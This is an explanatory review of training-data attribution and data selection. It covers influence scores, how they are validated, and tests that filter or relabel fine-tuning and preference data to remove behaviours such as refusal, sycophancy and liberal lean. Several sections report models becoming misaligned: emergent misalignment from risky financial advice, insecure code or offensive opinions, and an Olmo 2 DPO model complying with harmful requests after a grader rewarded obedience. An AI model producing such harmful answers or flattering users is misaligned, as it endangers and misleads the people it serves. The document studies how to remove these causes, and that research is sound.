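The linear datamodeling score is the standard measure for random subsets. In a typical version, *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) trains five models with different random seeds on each of 100 random halves of the training set. The seed determines the random parts of training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples.

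The prediction for a subset $S$ is the sum of its members' scores for one target:

$$\hat f(S) = \sum_{i\in S}\tau_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the amount by which example $i$ should lower the target's loss. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results over all the subsets, averaged over many targets.

Suppose the target is the question about a frozen program and there are four training examples. The scores are 0.5 for a question about a crashed browser, 0.2 for a printer question, 0.1 for the beekeeper's question and −0.3 for the mislabelled router question. The table shows the six possible ways to choose half of these examples, with invented results.

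| Training half | Predicted fall in loss | Actual fall in loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, printer | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Browser, beekeeper | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| Printer, beekeeper | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 | 4 |
| Browser, router | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 | 3 |
| Printer, router | −0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Beekeeper, router | −0.2 | 0.0 | 6 | 6 |

Four of the halves are ranked one place off, so the squared rank differences sum to 4 and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35), or 0.89. The correlation uses only the order of the predictions, not their sizes.

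*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) explains that adding up the scores assumes that examples don't interact. Duplicates break this assumption, but adding scores can still work well for random subsets. *Datamodels* (2022) showed that a simple sum predicted the outputs of image classifiers trained on new random subsets. However, the weights in that sum came from fitting the results of many earlier training runs, which takes much more compute than calculating gradients.

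#### What a value of 0.2 means

A linear datamodeling score of 0.2 is only slightly better than guessing. If the predicted and actual results follow a joint normal distribution, the predictions explain about 4% of the variation between subsets. Given two random subsets, the one with the better predicted result has the better actual result 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Of the subsets in the top tenth by prediction, about 18% are also in the top tenth by actual result.

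A low value can also come from noise in the training runs, because two models trained on the same subset with different seeds have different losses. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of this effect as

$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where $R$ is the number of seeds per subset and $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation was within about 0.02 of it in their tests. The table gives their median estimates of $\lambda$ and the highest value that a perfect method could reach.

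| Model and dataset | $\lambda$ | Maximum with one seed | Maximum with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, QNLI (question answering) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

With one seed per subset, a measured correlation of 0.2 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.42 on CIFAR-10 but 0.22 on QNLI, so values from different datasets are hard to compare. Vary and colleagues correct for the noise by training at least two models per subset and estimating how much they differ. In their tests, this reproduced the usual five-seed result with two to five times fewer training runs.

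The scores being tested also depend on the seed. *f-INE* (2025) calculated influence scores from three training runs and found that its scores varied 64% less, relative to their size, than those of LESS, the gradient method of Xia and colleagues. Averaging scores over several runs reduces this noise but takes more compute.

Researchers can train a small model hundreds of times, but *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as infeasible for larger language models. Developers also wouldn't remove a random half of the data in practice. A filter removes only the top-ranked examples, so a score could order random subsets fairly well and still rank the wrong examples at the top. Tests on alignment data therefore mostly remove the top-scored examples.

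### Broad behaviours mostly survive filtering

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviours that Olmo 3 picks up when it becomes a chat model. The chat model uses bold formatting, presents both sides of an argument, cites ethical frameworks, leans liberal, favours the Chinese government's positions, tells users that their feelings are valid, and refuses harmful requests.

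To make repeated training affordable, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the original data. They started from the version of the model that had been through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then scored every example for each behaviour in four ways:

- EK-FAC, an influence function with an approximate Hessian.
- A probe, trained to recognise hidden states from responses that show the behaviour.
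- An activation method, which compares how fine-tuning shifts the hidden states on an example with how it shifts them on prompts that bring out the behaviour.
- A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which read each example and rated it.

For each method and behaviour, they removed the top 10% of examples, retrained the model and compared the result with that of removing a random 10%. They later repeated the test with 25%. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers to 100 questions per behaviour.

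For behaviours other than refusal, removing the top-scored examples was generally no better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", but removing 10% of the data didn't make the model tell users any less often that their feelings were valid. Removing the examples that one probe scored highest appeared to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that training run had gone badly and the model scored low on every behaviour.

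Rosser and Lee also trained models only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. These models still came to present both sides and lean liberal, but they did not refuse more often. When Rosser and Lee added the examples with the highest refusal scores to the coding data, the model began to refuse, which is good evidence that those examples cause refusal.

They also deleted the bold markers from the training data, and the share of answers with bold text did not fall. One commenter disputed this result after running a quick replication with Claude's help. The commenter believed that the original test had changed only the coding data, and found that removing bold from the right data did reduce bold in the answers. Before fine-tuning, the model used bold in 69% of its answers in the replication, versus 29% in the original experiment. The commenter warned that the replication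 could contain subtle errors and that different questions might explain the difference in these rates.

Another commenter pointed out that Olmo's mid-training data already includes much that resembles the fine-tuning data. The authors agreed, and said this was why they had repeated key experiments on a version of the model from before mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better on that version, especially for validating feelings. They also accepted that their results provide no evidence about filtering pretraining data.

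The small training run is another limitation. On a test of whether an answer was usable as an assistant's reply, the model scored above zero 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3. A model that often fails to respond like an assistant may show less of every behaviour for that reason alone.

### Filtering works better on narrow targets

Rosser and Lee also tested their methods on a problem with a known source. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations. This caused emergent misalignment, in which the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

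| Removal method | Share of risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |
| True source labels | 100% | 0.0% |

The judge did best, probably because risky financial advice is easy to recognise by reading. EK-FAC found slightly more of the risky examples than the activation method, but left twice as many misaligned answers after retraining. The share of bad examples a method finds is therefore an imperfect guide to what retraining does.

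#### Concept Influence

EK-FAC may do poorly here because it asks which examples make particular answers more likely, and those answers contain much besides the unwanted behaviour. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the target's loss with a direction $v$ in the model's hidden states that represents a trait, such as malice. The quantity of interest is $f_v(x') = v\cdot h(x')$, which measures how far the hidden state $h(x')$ on a test input points in that direction. Adding training example $z$ to a dataset of $n$ examples changes this quantity by about

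$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f_v(x')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, so anyone using it should check which end of the ranking to remove.

Two shortcuts don't compute gradients. The vector filter scores an example by $v\cdot h_{\text{train}}$, using the hidden states on the training response. Projection difference, like DataShield, subtracts the hidden states on the model's own response, so the score is $v\cdot(h_{\text{train}}-h_{\text{own}})$. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference and about 1,170 with the full method.

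Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets, each half ordinary and half bad. The bad halves contained offensive opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code or mistaken mathematics. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the retrained models less malicious, according to a language-model judge. Training only on the top 10–20% often made them more malicious than training on everything. With insecure code, the judge's maliciousness rating rose from about 1 to about 10 out of 100.

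Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The shortcuts were competitive when the bad examples resembled the behaviour being measured, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes. Reddy and colleagues had a similar problem with insecure code, where gradients taken before fine-tuning barely predicted the unwanted behaviour. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend the shortcuts when the training data and the unwanted behaviour are closely related, and gradients when they are not.

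They also tried real data: English conversations from OpenAssistant, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all of it raised the model's score on MTBench, a conversation test, from 38 to 67, and its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest produced the same MTBench score and a malice score of 0.8. Malice rose with the amount of data, so some of the difference probably comes from training on fewer examples. The malice scores are also all very low, which makes this weaker evidence than the planted examples.

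#### A harmful behaviour from real preference data

The strongest success on unaltered alignment data comes from *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire compared the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model before and after DPO. Both versions refused to write a message spreading lies about a competitor. When the request included a 50-word limit, the earlier version still refused, but the DPO version complied 95% of the time.

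The method compares changes in behaviour with preference pairs:

1. Collect 150 harmful requests with formatting instructions that the earlier model refuses and the DPO model answers.
2. Run both responses through the earlier model, average the hidden states over each response, and subtract the refusal's average from the compliant answer's.
3. Average these differences into one vector, the probe.
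4. For each preference pair, subtract the rejected response's average hidden state from the preferred response's, and score the pair by the cosine between this difference and the probe.

A high score means the pair pushes the model in the same direction as the unwanted change. Adding the probe to the earlier model's hidden states made that model comply with harmful requests, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction, so the probe represents more than general compliance.

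The training set has about 378,000 pairs. Goodfire changed or removed the highest-scoring ones, repeated DPO, and tested the result on 120 requests from real users' conversations. GPT-5-mini judged 100 responses to each request.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
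| Remove every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response obeyed a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had chosen the preferred responses by grading answers against a rubric, and it apparently gave high grades to those that followed detailed instructions, even harmful ones. Swapping the labels turns each such pair into an example of refusing, which plausibly explains why swapping worked better than removing the pairs. Swapping also slightly reduced accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems.

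Dropping four of the 20 source models removes much more data. If all 20 contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would contain a response from at least one of the four. The 84% fall therefore doesn't show that choosing by source is more precise.

With 30,000 pairs removed, the probe beat both LESS and a ranking by GPT-5-mini. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the finished probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini. According to the post's main text, over-refusal on XSTest did not worsen, but according to its appendix, both filtering and swapping increased it slightly.

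### Finding unsafe examples among refusals

In the test with financial advice, the rest of the data was ordinary conversation. Real safety data is harder to sort because it also contains refusals of the kinds of harmful request that the unsafe examples answer. Jiao and colleagues' benchmark covers both situations. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, then repeated the test with safe responses to harmful prompts mixed in.

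They measured average precision, which is 1 if all the unsafe examples rank above all the others, and is below about 0.01 for a random ranking. The table gives results for scores calculated with Llama 3.1 8B and for two classifiers that judge content directly.

| Method | Ordinary data only | With safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 0.78 | 0.77 |
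| Similarity of hidden states | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Hidden-state similarity detected unsafe examples almost perfectly when the data didn't include the refusals. Once they were included, both it and the gradient methods flagged many refusals as unsafe, probably because refusals share a topic and style with the unsafe examples. The classifiers' results hardly changed. Retraining without the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe made the model safer, so even imperfect detection can help when the harmful set is small.

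Gradient methods did better on a different task, tracing a fact in a model's output to the training examples that taught it. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in those examples with wrong ones so that methods could not rely on matching words. With a 1-billion-parameter model, LESS ranked 50% of the supporting examples in its top 50, compared with 38% for hidden-state similarity and 31% for a keyword search. Removing the examples that gradient methods identified and then retraining changed the model's factual answers the most.

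### Why the results differ

A filter can remove a behaviour only if it removes nearly all the examples that teach it. Suppose that 5,000 of 25,000 examples encourage a behaviour and that any 1,000 of them are enough to teach it. If a filter removed 2,500 examples, all from those 5,000, the other 2,500 would remain and the model would still learn the behaviour. If only 200 examples encouraged it, the same filter could remove them all even if 92% of the examples it removed were irrelevant. In the test with financial advice, a random filter left half of the risky examples, and the model still gave about three-quarters as many misaligned answers as before.

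This kind of redundancy doesn't explain the remarks about valid feelings, because a 10% filter could have removed every example with that wording, and those examples make up far less than 10% of the data. Rosser and Lee think that many behaviours already exist in the mid-trained model as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any chat training brings them out together. When they began the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," it moved closer to the fine-tuned model on most behaviours without any training, though refusal did not increase.

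They also consider the possibility that fine-tuning does teach the behaviours, through faint cues spread over all the data. One commenter combined the two ideas, suggesting that the data strengthens a persona through cues no reader could recognise. One author called this explanation reasonable. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3 became more sycophantic even though almost none of its preference pairs concerned sycophancy, which fits the idea of a diffuse cause.

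The persona explanation is incomplete, though. Rosser and Lee's tests suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model to validate feelings, yet they could not filter this behaviour out of the mid-trained model's training data. A behaviour that fine-tuning teaches may still be hard to trace to particular examples.

Refusal is easier to filter because it depends on a recognisable kind of prompt, and other data doesn't teach it. Preference data may make it easier still. Some of Olmo 2's pairs favoured refusing and others favoured complying, so removing one kind shifts the balance, which may explain why removing 8% of the pairs had such a large effect. The Goodfire study also used the full DPO dataset, while Rosser and Lee had only a small sample, so the two studies differ in more than the type of behaviour.

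### Does selection beat random choice at equal cost?

The comparisons so far have ignored the computing power that scoring uses. A developer who picks examples at random can use that computing power to train on more data instead. In 2023, Kaddour and colleagues compared RHO-LOSS with random selection on this basis. They pretrained BERT, a small language model, for a fixed time and then measured its average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

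| Training time | Ordinary training | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 77.1 | 75.7 |
| 12 hours | 77.8 | 76.5 |
| 24 hours | 78.3 | 77.8 |

RHO-LOSS did slightly worse each time, even though the computing time for the holdout model wasn't counted. Another test also left out the time spent selecting batches, which allowed RHO-LOSS about 5.3 times as much computing time. Its loss on new text was then slightly better (2.19 compared with 2.21), but its GLUE score was still worse (77.2 compared with 77.8).

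They also criticised comparisons made partway through training. Models usually reach their best results only after the learning rate has fallen to its final value, so stopping an ordinary run early understates what a shorter schedule could have achieved. The original RHO-LOSS experiments mainly measured epochs to a target accuracy, which can have this problem. But the critics ran their own tests by pretraining BERT, a small model from 2018, on web text, so the results are weak evidence about fine-tuning a chat model on noisy safety data.

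#### The cost of scoring a pool

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, included the computing power used for scoring when they compared methods for selecting fine-tuning data, and found that many powerful methods were almost never the best use of computing power. Selection by loss became worthwhile only when the model being trained was about five times as large as the scoring model, and selection by gradients only when it was about ten times as large.

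The size of the selected set matters too. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, estimate that training a model with $N$ parameters takes $6N$ operations per token and a forward pass takes $2N$. Suppose a developer scores $P$ examples of equal length with one forward pass each, then trains on the best $K$ for two epochs. The cost per token position is

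$$2NP + 12NK$$

With the same compute, the developer could train on $K + P/6$ random examples. For a pool of 5.8 million, scoring takes as much compute as training on another 970,000 examples. That is about 97 times the compute needed to train on 10,000 selected examples, but only 39% of the compute needed to train on 2.5 million. LESS computes gradients for the whole pool three times, which takes $18NP$, so by this estimate it uses more compute than training on the entire pool for two epochs.

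Ivison and colleagues tested nine selection methods on pools of this size. They picked 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and general chat, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each selection. The table gives average scores over the tasks. "Balanced random" draws equally from each data source. IFD is the loss on an answer given its question, divided by the loss on the answer alone.

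| Method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle loss | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | 44.2 | too expensive |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

All three methods based on loss did worse than random selection, and did even worse when they had more data to choose from. A larger pool contains more extreme examples, and an example with a very high loss is often a bad one. None of the three compares a model with one trained on holdout data, so this isn't evidence against RHO-LOSS.

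RDS+ had the best average by a wide margin. It averages a model's last-layer hidden states over each example, with more weight on later tokens, and picks the examples closest to a few samples of the target task. When Ivison and colleagues selected hundreds of thousands to millions of examples for several tasks at once, RDS+ scored about two points higher than random selection and used less computing power in total. This is the best evidence that selection can be worth the computing power it uses, though random selection had no access to samples of the target tasks.

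Later studies support RDS+ less strongly. Jiao and colleagues used it to select data for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for each of three tests. It beat the average of three random selections by 2.2 points on MMLU (general knowledge) and 1.3 on BBH (reasoning), and tied on GSM8K. LESS scored slightly below random selection on all three. These comparisons used the same amount of training data, so random selection could have used more data for the same total compute. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), RDS+ scored 0.7 to 0.9 points below training on the full 2 million examples. A version with compressed hidden states scored 0.6 to 0.7 points above full-data training, using 3.5–5% of the data.

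#### Learning to predict the score

One way to reduce the compute needed is to score a small sample and train a network to predict the scores of the rest. Du, Li and Yang (2026) do this in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-Network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*. They train one model on the candidate data and another on both the candidate data and a holdout set, then score each sampled example by the difference between the two models' losses on it. This difference resembles the exact RHO-LOSS formula, which also uses a model trained on both datasets. A selection network then learns to predict the difference from the example's text.

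They trained the network on 50,000 examples, used it to choose from 197,000, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the selection. For each task, the table gives the average over three selection sizes.

| Method | GSM8K (mathematics) | Codex (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.2 | 27.9 |
| LESS | 21.3 | 26.6 |
| RDS+ | 20.9 | 28.2 |
| Selection network | 23.9 | 29.1 |

The programming scores move in steps of about 0.68 points, which suggests that the test has 148 problems. The network's lead over random selection on this test is only one or two problems. Its lead in mathematics is much larger and appears at every selection size.

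Training the selection network took 13.4 hours, and Du and colleagues did not test random selection with that much extra time. But increasing the random sample from 1,000 to 10,000 examples raised mathematics accuracy by only 2.7 points, so random selection might still have done worse with more data. Selection is most likely to be worth the extra time when, as here, the target is narrow and most of the pool is irrelevant to it.

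A safety experiment shows how much the network improves on the raw loss difference. The holdout set contained 100 harmful requests with refusals, so low-scoring examples should be the ones that weaken safety. Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples from each of two ordinary datasets and measured how often the fine-tuned model answered harmful requests. A higher rate means the method was better at finding damaging examples.

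| Method | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 39.6 |
| Raw loss difference | 8.2 | 73.8 |
| Selection network | 30.9 | 87.4 |

The raw difference worked well on Dolly but did worse than random selection on Alpaca. Both of its models had already trained on the examples they scored, so memorisation may have hidden some of the effect of the holdout data. Du and colleagues suggest that the network removes noise by learning patterns that many examples share. The experiment tests whether the method can find damaging examples, but doesn't measure how safe a model would be without them.

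### Single runs, model judges and tuned thresholds

Most of these results come from one training run per method. Ivison and colleagues averaged three runs for random selection but ran each of the other methods once. In Jiao and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, three random selections of the same size differed by up to 1.5 points, more than many of the reported gains. Rosser and Lee used 100 questions per evaluation. For a behaviour that appears in half of the answers, that gives a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so they could have missed a modest effect of filtering.

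Language models also graded most of the behaviours. In the Goodfire study, GPT-5-mini helped choose the 150 prompts that define the probe, graded the retrained models, and produced one of the rival rankings. If it mistakes crude jokes for harmful answers, the probe will detect crude jokes, and removing them will improve the final evaluation score. Rosser and Lee partly avoided this problem by using one company's model to score the training data and another's to grade the answers.

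Results also depend on choices such as how much data to remove. Goodfire removed 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 pairs, and the probe's 63% reduction came from the largest removal. At 3,000 pairs, both LESS and GPT-5-mini did better than the probe. The 84% reduction came from the best of four sets of source models, each picked by a different ranking. In pretraining tests, Jiao and colleagues reported each method at its best setting for how much randomness to add to the selection, and a poor setting could make a method worse than random choice. Developers who must make these choices before seeing results can expect smaller gains.

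## How scores change with model size

Scoring data with a large model takes a lot of compute. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimates that ranking all of a model's pretraining data by its influence on one prompt takes about as much compute as pretraining the model. Developers therefore often calculate scores with a proxy model, which is smaller than the one they want to train and stands in for it.

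Using scores from one model size to choose examples for another requires the scores to carry over. How much must carry over depends on the decision, and each requirement needs its own evidence. A developer choosing between two collections of refusals needs only their average effects to stay in the same order. To pick the best thousand refusals from one collection, the developer also needs the ranking of single examples to hold. Copying a rule such as "keep the easiest half" requires the best cut-off to stay the same too.

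### Why a score might change

A larger model has usually learned more in pretraining, so fewer examples are new to it. It can also learn examples that a small model can't. Suppose a nurse asks what dose of a common painkiller would be dangerous for a child, and the response calculates it from the child's weight. The holdout set contains similar calculations for other medicines. In each row of this invented table, the holdout model is the same size as the model in training.

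| Model in training | Its loss | Holdout model's loss | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Large, at the start of fine-tuning | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Large, halfway through fine-tuning | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The example looks like noise when the holdout model is small, because that model can't do the calculation. With a large holdout model that can do it, the same example becomes one of the most useful. By the middle of fine-tuning, the large model has learned the method from other examples, so the score drops again. A model that had learned the method in pretraining would start with the low score in the last row.

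Using both model sizes in one score can be worse. If the developer subtracts the small holdout model's loss from the large model's starting loss, the score is 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6. A familiar refusal with a loss of 0.1 under both models scores zero, so it ranks above the nurse's question. Small holdout models worked well in the original image experiments, but their losses can't show that an example is learnable if it is too hard for the small model.

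### Average effects of whole datasets

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether average effects carry over from small models to large ones. They pretrained language models of several sizes on ten training distributions. Six were natural collections, including Wikipedia, books, scientific articles and a general mixture. The other four were selections from web text, including one made up of the examples that an influence-based method rated most harmful to performance.

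The reference model had 760 million parameters, and the smallest proxy model had 40 million, 19 times fewer. Smaller models also trained on less text, so the smallest proxy used 370 times less compute than the reference model. Khaddaj and colleagues measured every model's loss on six test sets and checked whether the proxy and reference losses rose and fell together across the ten distributions.

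The correlation was generally high for a proxy with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute. The paper's appendix gives 82 million parameters and 85 times less compute for what appears to be the same comparison, so the exact gap is uncertain. The smallest proxy also agreed well with the reference model on four test sets, but less well on SQuAD (questions about a passage) and TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions).

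A proxy could be informative even when its answers were no better than random guesses, as happened on two multiple-choice tests. The loss can fall before the answers improve. For example, if a model's probability for the correct option rises from 0.20 to 0.24 while a wrong option stays at 0.30, the loss falls by 0.18 even though the answer is still wrong.

These results are all from pretraining, and the largest model had under a billion parameters. The ten distributions also differ far more than two safety datasets would. A model trained only on scientific articles will probably predict ordinary web pages badly at any size, and extreme cases like this make a high correlation easier to get.

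#### Closer alternatives

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared datasets that are more alike. They pretrained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections of text, many of which were filtered versions of one another. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model. With small models of 150 million parameters, this was true for about 80% of pairs.

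The accuracy of small models' predictions varied widely between tests. Some science questions were predictable with 100,000 times less compute than the target model used, but on one set of yes-or-no questions the predictions were little better than chance. Measuring the probability a model gave to the correct answer, instead of how often it answered correctly, improved predictions on several tests. This fits what Khaddaj and colleagues found for models that guess at random.

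Choosing correctly in most pairs doesn't guarantee a good final choice. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), an analysis of the same results, points out that 25 collections form 300 pairs. A ranking that puts the worst collection first and the rest in the right order gets only 24 pairs wrong, so it is 92% accurate. A developer who followed it would still choose the worst collection, whose average benchmark accuracy was 7.6 percentage points below the best. The small models did not produce this worst case, but none of them was more than 89% accurate.

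#### The learning rate

Rankings can also change when model size stays the same. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web dataset, one with more duplicates removed. A slight increase in the learning rate changed which version was better.

They explain this with the effect of a single training step. With learning rate $\eta$, the loss on a validation set changes by about

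$$-\eta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 c$$

where $a$ is the dot product of the training and validation gradients, as in TracIn, and $c$ measures how sharply the validation loss curves in the direction of the step. Suppose dataset A has $a = 5$ and $c = 40$, and dataset B has $a = 4$ and $c = 10$. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.048 and B by 0.040. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.30 and B by 0.35, so the order reverses.

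Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which makes the second term negligible. They tested this on 23 pretraining datasets, tuning the larger target model separately for each. The rank correlation between proxy and target was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at low ones. Their experiments made only one pass over the data, and they describe repeated passes as a harder problem. Fine-tuning often makes several passes, so lowering the learning rate may not work as well there.

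### Rankings of single examples

Khaddaj and colleagues also compared losses on individual test questions. The small and large models' losses agreed on most questions from HellaSwag, which tests choosing the best ending for a passage, but less on SQuAD. The training data still varied by whole distributions, so this result does not show that the same training examples help both models.

Their image experiments come closer to that claim. They used TRAK, a relative of influence functions, to estimate how each training image affects each test image. They then measured how well scores from smaller networks predicted the behaviour of the largest one. On ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, this measure, called the linear datamodeling score, fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even for networks about 1,000 times smaller than the largest. On CIFAR-10, it fell sharply only for even smaller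 networks.

The small proxy was nearly as good as the large network, but both were weak predictors. Their scores had correlations of 0.21 and 0.19 with the true effects. Two weak predictors can be equally accurate without agreeing. If their errors were unrelated, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of only about 0.04 with each other. Khaddaj and colleagues found that the two models' highest- and lowest-ranked images overlapped heavily for several test images, so the real agreement is probably higher.

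#### Language models with 7 and 35 billion parameters

Ruis and colleagues studied two much larger models that the company Cohere had trained on the same data. They estimated the influence of 5 million pretraining documents on each model's answers to factual and mathematical questions. For the 36 questions that both models answered, the correlation between the two models' influence scores was only 0.02.

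This result is the most direct evidence against using one model size's rankings for another, though it may understate how much the sizes agree. Nearly all of the 5 million documents have little to do with any one question, so noise in their scores could hide agreement about the few relevant ones. Each model also wrote its own answers, so the scores were not always for the same text.

The two models did agree on which kinds of document were influential. For mathematical questions, pages from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were over-represented among the most influential documents by a factor of 50 for the smaller model and 62 for the larger one. For factual questions, Wikipedia pages were over-represented by factors of 5 and 6, respectively. A developer could therefore use a small model to decide which sources to include, even if they couldn't trust its choice of individual documents.

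#### Wording and meaning

The kind of training text that influences a model may also change as models grow. According to Ruis and colleagues, Grosse and colleagues studied models with up to 50 billion parameters in 2023 and found that larger models relied on training text more abstractly related to their output. For a question about killing a frozen program, a small model's most influential examples might contain the word "kill", while a larger model's might explain other computer problems in different words. If so, a small proxy would select the wrong examples for a large model, even if the proxy's own scores were perfectly accurate.

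Some results from Ruis and colleagues fit this pattern. They searched the 500 most influential documents for each factual question and found the answer for 55% of the smaller model's questions but 30% of the larger model's. However, the two models answered mostly different factual questions, so size may not explain the gap.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on small models. They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, with and without sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction. This let them pick test sentences that a model got right only if it had seen the construction in training. They then counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences for each test sentence contained the construction.

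Reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself", showed the clearest change. Models trained on little text relied more on sentences with the same construction, while those trained on more text relied more on related ones, such as "the boy hurt his knee". For three other constructions, the amount of training made only a modest difference. The larger training runs also used a larger model, and there was only one run of each size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from that of data.

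Wording still matters in small models. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) found that the examples ranked highest by influence partly overlapped with those ranked highest by a keyword search, in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Neither study shows how far the shift towards meaning continues in much larger models, or whether it occurs in safety training.

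### Reusing selected examples

Developers can select data with a small model, train the large model on it and measure the result, without comparing rankings. Khaddaj and colleagues did this for pretraining, using proxy models with 125, 350 and 760 million parameters to select text for the 760-million-parameter model. They chose the examples that TRAK rated most helpful for SQuAD or for LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

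The data each proxy model selected was much better than random data. The benefit began to shrink once the proxy's compute fell to about a quarter of the target model's, although the two models' average losses had stayed closely correlated even with a 175-fold gap in compute. Selecting individual examples therefore seems to need a larger proxy than comparing whole datasets.

By the paper's estimates, using the smallest proxy instead of the largest reduced training compute by a factor of 34 but total compute by a factor of only 6.2, because scoring 80 million examples takes far more compute than training the proxy. Even with the smallest proxy, scoring took about six times as much compute as training the target model once, which makes sense only if the developer can use the scores for several models.

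#### Fine-tuning data

*InstructDiff* (2026) reports a similar test for fine-tuning on mathematics. Its score is based on differences in entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty. The table shows the average result on five mathematics tests after fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on data selected by different models.

| Data selected by | Average score of the 7B model |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28.4 |
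| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.6 |

Examples chosen by the 0.5-billion-parameter model gave 45% of the improvement over random choice that the 7-billion-parameter model's own selection gave, and those chosen by the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave only 31%. Both small models therefore beat random choice but lost more than half the benefit, although the paper concludes that they keep most of the gains. There is no obvious reason why the smaller of the two should do better, so some of the difference between them is probably noise.

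*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found better agreement between model sizes by comparing whole subsets. It searches for the best sequence of filters by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the examples that remain after each candidate sequence. When the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on subsets from this search, the rankings of the subsets at the two sizes had a correlation of 0.82, though this was a single check on reasoning tests.

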